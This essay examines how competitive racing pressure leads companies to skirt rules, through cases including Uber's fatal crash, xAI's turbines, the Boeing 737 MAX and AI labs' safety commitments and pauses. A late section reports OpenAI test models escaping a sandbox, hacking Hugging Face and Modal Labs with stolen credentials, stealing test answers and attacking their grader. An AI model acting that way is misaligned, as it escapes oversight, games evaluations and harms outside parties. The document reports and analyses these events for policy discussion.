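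Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books may not even deter piracy by a young company that values speed. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in the month of the settlement, so the payment was about 0.8% of its value. If having the books early made the company even 1% more valuable, its owners gained more than the settlement cost them. In May 2021, Anthropic had raised $124 million, and a payment twelve times as large would have destroyed it. But a court case takes years, and by the time it ends, a start-up has either failed and has no money left to pay or succeeded and can afford to.

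A larger fine might not work much better, because a company can't lose more than it has. An order to stop using a model would threaten what a lab gained by hurrying. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to withdraw any model.

### A test on public roads

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had not agreed to take part in a test and had no way of knowing it was under way.

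The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the data on her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but to prevent false alarms, Uber had built in a one-second delay before braking. The car was still going at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

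Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash, and its braking system avoided Herzberg in 17.

A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight as further contributing factors.

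There is plenty of evidence that Uber thought it was in a race. Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, said in 2016 that if another company deployed self-driving taxis first, Uber would no longer be "a thing". In texts that emerged in a lawsuit by Waymo, Google's sister company, Uber's head of self-driving, Anthony Levandowski, told Kalanick that they were in a race they needed to win. The Information later reported that five days before the crash, a manager, Robbie Miller, had emailed executives to warn that the cars were having too many accidents.

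The New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to go 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles. The companies may have counted human takeovers differently, but that alone would not easily explain such a large gap. Uber still hoped to launch a driverless service by the end of the year. Its engineers also had a reason to hurry unrelated to Waymo, because Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the programme and was due to visit.

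This rivalry plausibly contributed to the fatal design choices, though the NTSB did not draw that link. Waymo was in the same race and the same state, but it ran its tests much more carefully. It had more room to be careful because it was far ahead and had been working on the problem since 2009.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed amount. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

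### When a government can agree for everyone

A good argument against requiring everyone's consent is that nobody could ever test a self-driving car if every person who might meet one had to approve it. Refusing also harms people, since human drivers are dangerous too, and more than 36,000 people died on American roads in 2018. In a Waymo study published in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's own researchers did the study, but if they are even roughly right, giving every pedestrian a veto would have led to more deaths. Societies have long built railways and power lines over some people's objections, and elected governments exist partly to make such decisions.

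That reply is convincing for risks on public roads, where individual consent is impossible, but it requires the government to do its part. Uber moved cars to Arizona in December 2016 after California revoked their registrations because Uber refused to apply for a testing permit. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company "with open arms and wide open roads". As an elected official, he had the authority to do so, but he gave Uber permission without finding out what its testing involved. The state knew little about how Uber tested its cars, and it suspended the programme only after Herzberg's death.

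The argument also partly applies to data centres. People all over the world would use the models run at a data centre in Piqua, but only people in the area would hear the noise, so a town may refuse a project that would do more good than harm overall. One refusal matters little if the developer can build elsewhere. If most towns refuse, a state or national government could reasonably overrule them and compensate the residents, but it would have to do so openly and answer for it at the next election. Piqua's commissioners used their legal power to agree on their residents' behalf while hiding who the agreement was with.

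The argument that getting consent would take too long is least convincing for books. A lab can find the authors, or at least their publishers, and it can train on other books if some refuse. Judge Vince Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that requiring payment would stop the technology, because companies that expect to earn billions of dollars from it would find a way to pay. Licensing millions of books one at a time would be slow, but an organisation that collects fees for many authors at once would remove most of the delay, and such organisations already exist for music played on the radio.

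Even an elected government can consent only for its own people. American voters might knowingly accept a risk of catastrophe in exchange for faster medical progress, but people in other countries would share the danger without a vote.

A developer in a hurry could still ask for residents' consent much earlier than Meta did in Piqua. Land options already fix the price before the public hears about a project, so a developer that holds them doesn't need secrecy to stop sellers from demanding more. It could then give its name, publish the project's expected water and power use, and let residents vote before it buys the land. The vote could take place while engineers design the buildings and the developer waits for a grid connection. If residents voted no, the developer would lose what it had spent on the options and some planning work, but it would not yet have ordered the chips.

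## Permits, disclosure rules and lobbying

Many rules require a company to wait for a permit or publish something before it goes ahead. A company in a hurry can comply, read the rule narrowly and argue that it doesn't cover the project, break the rule and accept the penalty, or lobby to change it. Companies often combine these responses, and their choice depends partly on how much they value finishing a month sooner.

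### How much delay a fine can buy

A company that cares only about money will comply with a rule if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > months saved by not complying × value of a month's lead

Suppose a lab could release a model half a month earlier by skipping a required safety report, and values each month of lead at $50 million. Skipping the report is worth $25 million to the lab. If there is a 50% chance that the state will fine it $1 million, the expected fine is $500,000. At the same odds, the fine would have to exceed $50 million before the lab had a financial reason to comply.

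The table applies the same assumptions to the maximum fines under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The last column is the longest delay the lab would accept to avoid the fine.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | 7 hours |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | 7 hours |
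| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $1.5 million | 22 hours |
| EU AI Act, for a model developer with $20 billion in revenue | $600 million (3% of revenue) | $300 million | 6 months |

The state fines are useful despite being small, because both laws mainly require documents. A lab can write most of a safety report while it is still testing the model, and a small fine is enough to enforce a rule that causes no delay. A state that wanted labs to wait a month would need a much larger penalty.

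The more a lab believes it gains from being first, the less a fixed fine deters it. A lab that valued a month's lead at only $500,000 would wait the whole month to avoid the same $1 million fine.

Real companies have other reasons to obey the law, including their reputation, their employees' consciences and the risk that a court will order them to stop. A company can avoid much of this trouble by interpreting a rule narrowly. If the regulator accepts the interpretation, the company loses no time. Even if a court rejects it two years later, the company will have kept working in the meantime.

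### Power for xAI's first data centre

A subsidiary of xAI leased a site in Memphis, Tennessee, in March 2024. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an annotated guide to the permits and lawsuits, reports that the data centre, Colossus 1, took 122 days to build and was operating by July. The local utility could supply only 50 megawatts by August. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's federally owned power company, did not approve another 150 megawatts until November.

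xAI made up the difference with gas turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP later sued xAI, and the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) counts 16 turbines in August 2024 and 35 by the end of March 2025, with a total capacity of 421 megawatts. None had an air permit. The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major stationary source of pollution, which here means one that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year.

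Shelby County's health department granted a permit for 15 xAI turbines on 2 July 2025, more than a year after the first ones arrived. The same day, it published its view that temporary turbines of any size are "nonroad engines", a class of movable equipment that needs no such permit. The NAACP and a local group appealed. In December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal six to one, accepting xAI's statement that it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board therefore never decided whether xAI had needed a permit for them.

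A month later, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalized a rule that, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, treats turbines that serve one site for a long time as stationary "even when portable". By then, xAI was using the same approach in another state.

### Four days for an exemption in Mississippi

On 25 July 2025, xAI emailed Mississippi's environmental regulator about putting turbines in Southaven, just across the state line, to power its second data centre. The company said it considered this "allowed" without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, on condition that each turbine stayed on its trailer, which made it "mobile", and was removed within 12 months. The first three turbines were on site by 1 August, and by late December there were 27, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts.

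The NAACP argues that Mississippi's federally approved air rules exempt mobile sources but not temporary ones, and that "mobile" refers to things like cars and trains, which pollute while they move. A federal standard for turbines calls one stationary if it does not move under its own power while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability." DeSoto County News quoted Patrick Anderson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, as saying the usual exceptions covered something like a backup diesel engine "you might tow behind a car".

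xAI had a reasonable reply, since it had asked the responsible agency and received a written answer. A spokesperson said the turbines complied with all applicable laws, as Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) reports. That article also pointed out that the plaintiffs could not win by showing that many Black people lived nearby. They had to identify a missing permit or a breached standard.

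On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), she found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that this position did not bind the court and that the plant was not a mobile source. She has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law or owes a penalty.

The turbines have kept running. In May 2026, the NAACP asked for an order to stop them, but the court postponed the hearing planned for August. xAI had 57 turbines by June, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), though The Next Web's *The US government is defending xAI’s polluting turbines* reports around 46. Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026) reports that xAI has agreed with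 the state to remove them all by July 2027, almost two years after the first arrived under a 12-month exemption.

### What the permit would have changed

In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant for the same site, with 41 turbines of different models. Comparing the two plants gives a rough idea of what a permit achieves.

| | Turbines without permits | Permanent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 495 megawatts | 1,200 megawatts |
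| Nitrogen oxides per year | about 1,700 tons (plaintiffs' estimate) | 423 tons (legal limit) |
| Per megawatt | 3.4 tons | 0.35 tons |

Nitrogen oxides help form smog, and the area already has too much of it. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. The 1,700 tons is the most the turbines could emit, and some of them have modern pollution controls. Even so, a tenfold difference is large enough for the permit to matter.

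The NAACP is asking for fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. At that rate, one violation a day from 1 August 2025 to the October ruling would come to about $57 million. By the earlier estimate for an idle gigawatt, half a gigawatt of unused chips and buildings would lose about $4.7 million in value a day, or 38 times the maximum daily fine for one violation. If the court counted each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $3.4 million a day, which is still less than the lost value.

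A court order to switch off the turbines is a much bigger threat. xAI told the court that without them, its chatbot Grok "would largely cease to function".

Hurry clearly shaped these decisions. xAI boasted on its website of a construction speed "outpacing every estimate", and the pressure had reached officials too, since emails between the EPA and the Mississippi regulator mention a "rush to get this permit finalized". Competition is a likely reason, because xAI was founded in 2023 and had to catch up with OpenAI and Google. But a company with no rivals would also dislike paying for idle chips, and the court papers do not distinguish between the two motives.

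### National security as a defence

In June 2026 the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit and have it dismissed. Its filing, *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), cites the president's policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance". A Defense Department official called Grok's availability "a matter of paramount national security" and wrote that Grok was one of only three models suitable for critical work on secret and top-secret networks. Mississippi also opposed the suit, warning of damage to its economy.

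The department argued that the court should not weigh these reasons, because only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce federal law. Judge Brown let the government join the case in October but refused to let it dismiss the suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). She later wrote that the plaintiffs were suing on their own behalf and not using the government's power. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI, seeking to pause the case, has also told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

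If the official is right, switching off the turbines could do real harm. But that argument is much stronger after construction than before it, when regulators at a permit hearing would have had to consider only a delay. Once a company has built first, users and perhaps an army depend on the result, which becomes a reason not to enforce the rule the company skipped.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a ruling for the plaintiffs in the case would confirm that a state agency's approval does not necessarily protect a company from private lawsuits. The October rulings suggest the same, which makes a narrow reading riskier for the next developer.

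### Boeing's answer to the A320neo

Aviation has much stricter safety rules than AI, and the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case of a company subject to those rules while under competitive pressure. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular aircraft with engines that burned about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an all-new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. It also agreed to buy 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet launched. Boeing's board approved that aircraft, the MAX, the next month.

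The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had set out to sell the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so the promise could have cost Boeing $150 million on that order.

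In 2013 Boeing employees discussed the risk that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They decided to present it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a false activation in four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result catastrophic.

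Boeing employees also did much of the checking. American law lets the FAA appoint a manufacturer's staff to certify parts of an aircraft, because the agency could not employ enough experts to do it all. The committee found that some of these representatives knew about problems and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

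The committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also noted that the aircraft had met the FAA's requirements. Boeing responded to the rules mainly by describing MCAS in a way that kept the requirements light. The officials who might have objected depended on Boeing for their information.

### Schedule pressure and cost pressure

Airbus's lead put Boeing under pressure to finish sooner. The committee described a countdown clock in a conference room and a factory manager who asked Boeing in 2018 to stop production because his workers were exhausted. Boeing was also under pressure to spend less or save customers money. Managers rejected a backup system for measuring airspeed partly because of its cost and the training it might require.

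One way to tell them apart is to ask whether an extra year would have changed the decision. Another year might have given engineers time to retest MCAS after they made it more powerful in 2016. But Boeing would still have wanted to avoid simulator training because of its promise to Southwest and airlines' training budgets. Boeing delivered the first MAX nearly six years after launching the program, so lack of time cannot explain everything.

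Competition with Airbus contributed to the pressure on Boeing both to hurry and to save money, but these pressures need different remedies. A later deadline helps people who are rushing, but a company that wants to save money can leave out the same safeguard however much time it has. An AI lab may give testers only a week because it is short of time, but if it gives its safety team too few chips for four years, it has decided to use them for something else.

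Boeing faced a similar calculation to xAI's. In 2021 it agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, as part of a $2.5 billion settlement, for deceiving the FAA. The 20-month grounding of the MAX cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, about 80 times the penalty. Regulators had the power to ground the plane all along, but used it only after the second crash.

### Google's late model card

Disclosure rules restrict a company less than permits do, because it can go ahead as soon as it has published the information. One form of disclosure is the model card, which describes what an AI model can do, how its developer tested it and what its limits are. In July 2023 Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports for all significant new models.

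Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. Within a week, it made the model available to free users. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release "experimental" and would publish a card when the model became generally available. She said Google had already tested the model for safety.

The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. It was six pages long, and critics complained that it did not mention Google's own safety framework. A fuller version followed later that month. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety commitment with the release, and Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

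Google interpreted "experimental" narrowly, since anybody could use the model. Doshi also told TechCrunch that Google was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry, so competition probably explains the launch date. It is a weaker explanation for the missing card, because if the tests were finished, a few people could have written the six pages before the launch without delaying it. Google may have had little reason to prioritize the card, because companies faced no consequences for publishing one late.

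### What the state laws require

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has made some of these promises legal duties. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computing and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

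Under SB 53, Google would have had to publish its report by the time it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law does not treat giving a model to outsiders as a release if the main purpose is for them to develop or evaluate it. A company could try to claim this exception for an "experimental" release, but that would be hard to argue for a model that anyone with a free account could use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for frameworks but a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the fines by 90%.

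Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. These audits matter because without them, California and New York depend mostly on what the labs write about themselves.

None of these laws makes a lab wait a fixed time before release. SB 53 also lets each lab write its own framework, so a lab can make few commitments that it could later violate. A lab can also weaken a commitment later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

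### A disputed breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as having a "high" ability to carry out cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's framework required models at that level to have safeguards against acting on bad aims of their own, and that OpenAI had released this model without them.

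OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model had both high cyber ability and the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it had no evidence of the second. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's explanation may match what its staff meant when they wrote the framework. But a lab benefits from ambiguity in its own rules, as xAI benefited from the word "mobile". OpenAI can also rewrite the text. An independent auditor could help by asking what an ambiguous sentence means before a release depends on it.

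OpenAI released the model on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which is consistent with the two companies racing. But the accusation is about whether a safeguard was necessary, and nobody has shown that OpenAI left it out to save time.

### "The Chinese won't pause"

In September 2026, after several AI researchers called for a slowdown, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

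This argument against the United States stopping alone is hard to dismiss. A country that gave up its lead would probably lose influence over how others build AI, and Bessent has no way to make Chinese companies stop. The argument is much weaker against ordinary rules. If American labs lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, as Amodei has estimated, a safety report that delayed every American release by two weeks would cause a one-time loss of 4% to 8% of that lead. If labs wrote the reports during testing, they might lose none of it.

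A six-month wait for an air permit is a more serious delay, because it could be as long as a developer's entire lead over its competitors. The government could shorten the wait by hiring more people to review permits. Exempting the turbines from the permit requirement saves the same time but leaves the neighbours with the pollution.

The comparison with China also leaves out China's own rules, which since 2023 have required companies to register many public AI services and assess their security before launch. These checks focus largely on political content and may do little to prevent a catastrophe, but they show that a country can compete in AI while making companies wait for approval.

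The argument has influenced proposals for federal pre-emption, in which national law or policy overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, saying American companies needed freedom from burdensome rules to win a race with adversaries.

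A company that operates nationally can fairly complain about having to follow 50 different state laws. But federal pre-emption can replace those laws with a single strong standard or with nothing, and the complaint about inconsistency justifies only the single strong standard.

The EU has also postponed some of its rules. The AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The EU delayed them partly out of concern for European competitiveness and partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The postponement does not cover the separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including frontier labs, which have applied since August 2025.

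### OpenAI's lobbying on audits

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, sees a gap between what AI companies say and what they pay lobbyists to do. He said OpenAI, for example, had tried to weaken or block bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. According to Axios, OpenAI replied that it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he would prefer to have such a policy. Neither statement explains why the company would oppose audits.

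Bores is not neutral, since a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced a campaign against him in 2025. But his complaint fits earlier events. In May 2023, Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models. A month later, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024, the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required annual audits, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

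Somebody can sincerely want a national licensing system and still think a particular state's audit bill is badly written, especially while few auditors know how to examine a frontier model. To make that case convincingly, a company would publish the audit law it would accept and lobby for it as hard as it lobbies against other audit bills.

OpenAI has also used the race in its lobbying. In March 2025 it told the White House that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data while American ones lost the right to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI may believe this, but it would also save a great deal of money if the government agreed, so the statement is weak evidence of how close the race is.

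### Rules that cost time without protecting anyone

Some rules slow companies down for little benefit. A lab may soon have to report the same incident to California and New York on different forms with different deadlines, while its staff are still trying to contain it. If high-risk duties had applied without technical standards, European companies would have had to guess how to comply. A permit application can also wait months for review, a delay that does nothing to reduce air pollution.

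The case for delaying a launch depends on what happens during the delay. In Southaven, a full permit process would have required a study of the effect on local air, a chance for residents to comment and the best available pollution controls. The plaintiffs say those controls could cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 90% on the turbines that lacked them. If officials only confirm what a company has written, they could do so after the launch.

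Critics of regulation are also right that big companies bear fixed costs more easily. A $2 million audit is 0.01% of revenue for a lab that makes $20 billion a year, but 2% for one that makes $100 million. The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly avoids this problem, but it also means a small lab could build a dangerous model under lighter rules.

### When a rule binds everyone

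The models of AI races suggest that a limit on every competitor relieves pressure that one company cannot relieve alone. A disclosure rule can do this on a small scale. If every lab must spend two weeks writing a report before a launch, each launches two weeks later and their order stays the same, whereas a lab that writes one alone may lose its place. A safety manager can then ask for the two weeks without having to justify falling behind.

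Managers who want their lab to be careful therefore have a selfish reason to support such rules. They also have a reason to prefer rules that match what their lab already does, since the cost of complying then falls on competitors. A rule supported for this reason may still be good, but legislators should ask labs with different practices what they think of it.

A common rule relieves the pressure to be first only if it is enforced. Suppose a rule would delay each of three labs by a month, the expected fine for ignoring it is $500,000, and each lab values the month at $50 million. Two comply because they respect the law, and the third ignores it. The third gains a month on both rivals for 1% of what it thinks the month is worth. A weakly enforced rule can therefore reward the least careful company. A fine that grows with revenue, or a court's power to suspend a product until its developer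 complies, would make ignoring the rule much less attractive.

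## Safety commitments, pauses and shared limits on speed

No American law on frontier AI limits how fast a lab may develop it, so the pace depends largely on what labs promise. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and note that most risk management is still voluntary. If only one lab keeps such a promise, it may fall behind, so OpenAI and Anthropic have both written promises that depend on what their rivals do.

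### Promises that depend on rivals

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The Charter suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

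Safety frameworks came later and dealt with careless rivals. The table compares the Charter with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| | What the lab promised | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | To compete for AGI only until a careful rival is close | OpenAI judges that such a rival is close, and helps it |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | To apply set safeguards to high-risk models | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
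| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | To pause if its safety measures fell behind its models | A rival passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | To delay development if the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic does not consider itself the leader |

The Charter's promise is the most generous, because OpenAI would stop competing entirely. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough to help, and a lab that considers its rivals careless never has to keep such a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic are still competing, although both now think they may be close to automating AI research.

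*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new list of principles for OpenAI, neither repeats this promise nor mentions the Charter. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before going further. That is a weaker promise, since two companies can collaborate on safety and still race. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

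OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to confirm that the risks have really changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly, before it relaxes its safeguards. The company must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its old policy included a promise to pause, with an exception, while the new one includes no general promise to pause on its own. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training while its competitors raced ahead.

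### How two careful labs can both relax

Suppose two labs each promise eight weeks of testing before a release, but each may cut this to two weeks if it believes the other has. Neither wants to go first. Each month, though, each lab has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cut its tests, perhaps because of a rumour or an early launch. The chance that neither makes this mistake in a year is

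0.95²⁴ = 29%

so there is a 71% chance that one lab relaxes because of something that never happened. The other lab then sees a real two-week test and relaxes too. Both have kept their promises, and both now test for two weeks.

Checking first makes collapse much less likely. If a lab relaxes only when two independent sources agree, and each source is wrong 5% of the time, the monthly chance of a mistake falls to 0.25%. The chance that the arrangement collapses within a year is then about 6%. OpenAI's requirements to confirm a change and announce it therefore help, and an announcement also lets the rival correct a mistake. The labs would still need a rule for returning to eight weeks, because otherwise each would wait for the other.

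Labs mainly defend such exceptions by arguing that once a rival has released something dangerous, holding back a similar model protects few people. This is often right for misuse, because a criminal will use whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a second weak one adds little danger. The argument is mostly wrong for loss of control, because each model can go wrong separately. If one careless lab has a 2% chance of causing a disaster this way, a second equally careless lab raises the total chance to almost 4%.

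Critics also reply that a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep. If a lab may drop the promise once rivals pull ahead, the promise mainly covers periods when the lab could be careful without falling behind. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's new policy. The best defence of the change is that a lab should not advertise a promise it expects to break, since governments might rely on it and put off making rules.

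### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly because the company feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, on the same day as GPT-4.

Anthropic made a sacrifice by unilaterally holding back its chatbot, which might have been the first popular one. The Atlantic later reported that rumours inside OpenAI about an Anthropic chatbot contributed to the decision to launch ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff had heard about the product but apparently not that Anthropic was holding it back. If Anthropic had announced its restraint, OpenAI might have felt less hurried, though it might also have seen a chance to get ahead.

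Around that time, some people understood Anthropic to have promised never to release a model that would advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, got that impression from Dario Amodei. Anthropic never made this a firm public commitment, so when it later released models that led the field, nobody could show that it had broken a promise.

### The breach at Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses

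In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment while the company was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, found an unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs.

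The damage was small, but Amodei was worried because the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the research model. In August, the company announced that it was pausing some model work and slowing the release of Astra, its next major model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its framework. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. Astra was not involved in the July breach, but Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment",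 meaning that their behaviour departed from what the company intended.

OpenAI announced Astra in early September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had already recorded an interview for the announcement, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The slower release therefore delayed Astra by about five weeks at most. Meanwhile OpenAI was rewriting the framework, with good reason, because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. But when a company rewrites a limit just as a model may have reached it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model became safer or the limit was loosened. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing Astra's results under both versions of the framework.

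Later that month, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused both training and evaluation "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's 2026 article *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*).

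These pauses are evidence against the claim that no lab can slow down alone. OpenAI announced its pause in August, days after Anthropic had said that its own most capable models did not need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But OpenAI had reasons besides public safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

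### Anthropic's six weeks

In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei writes that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. He adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, caused the delay.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety research, and Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier.

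| | What stopped or slowed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Release of Claude, until March 2023 | Development of Claude |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Part of its training, for two weeks | Preparations to release Astra |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most powerful models | Product launches, including a personal assistant that month |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Use of its existing models |

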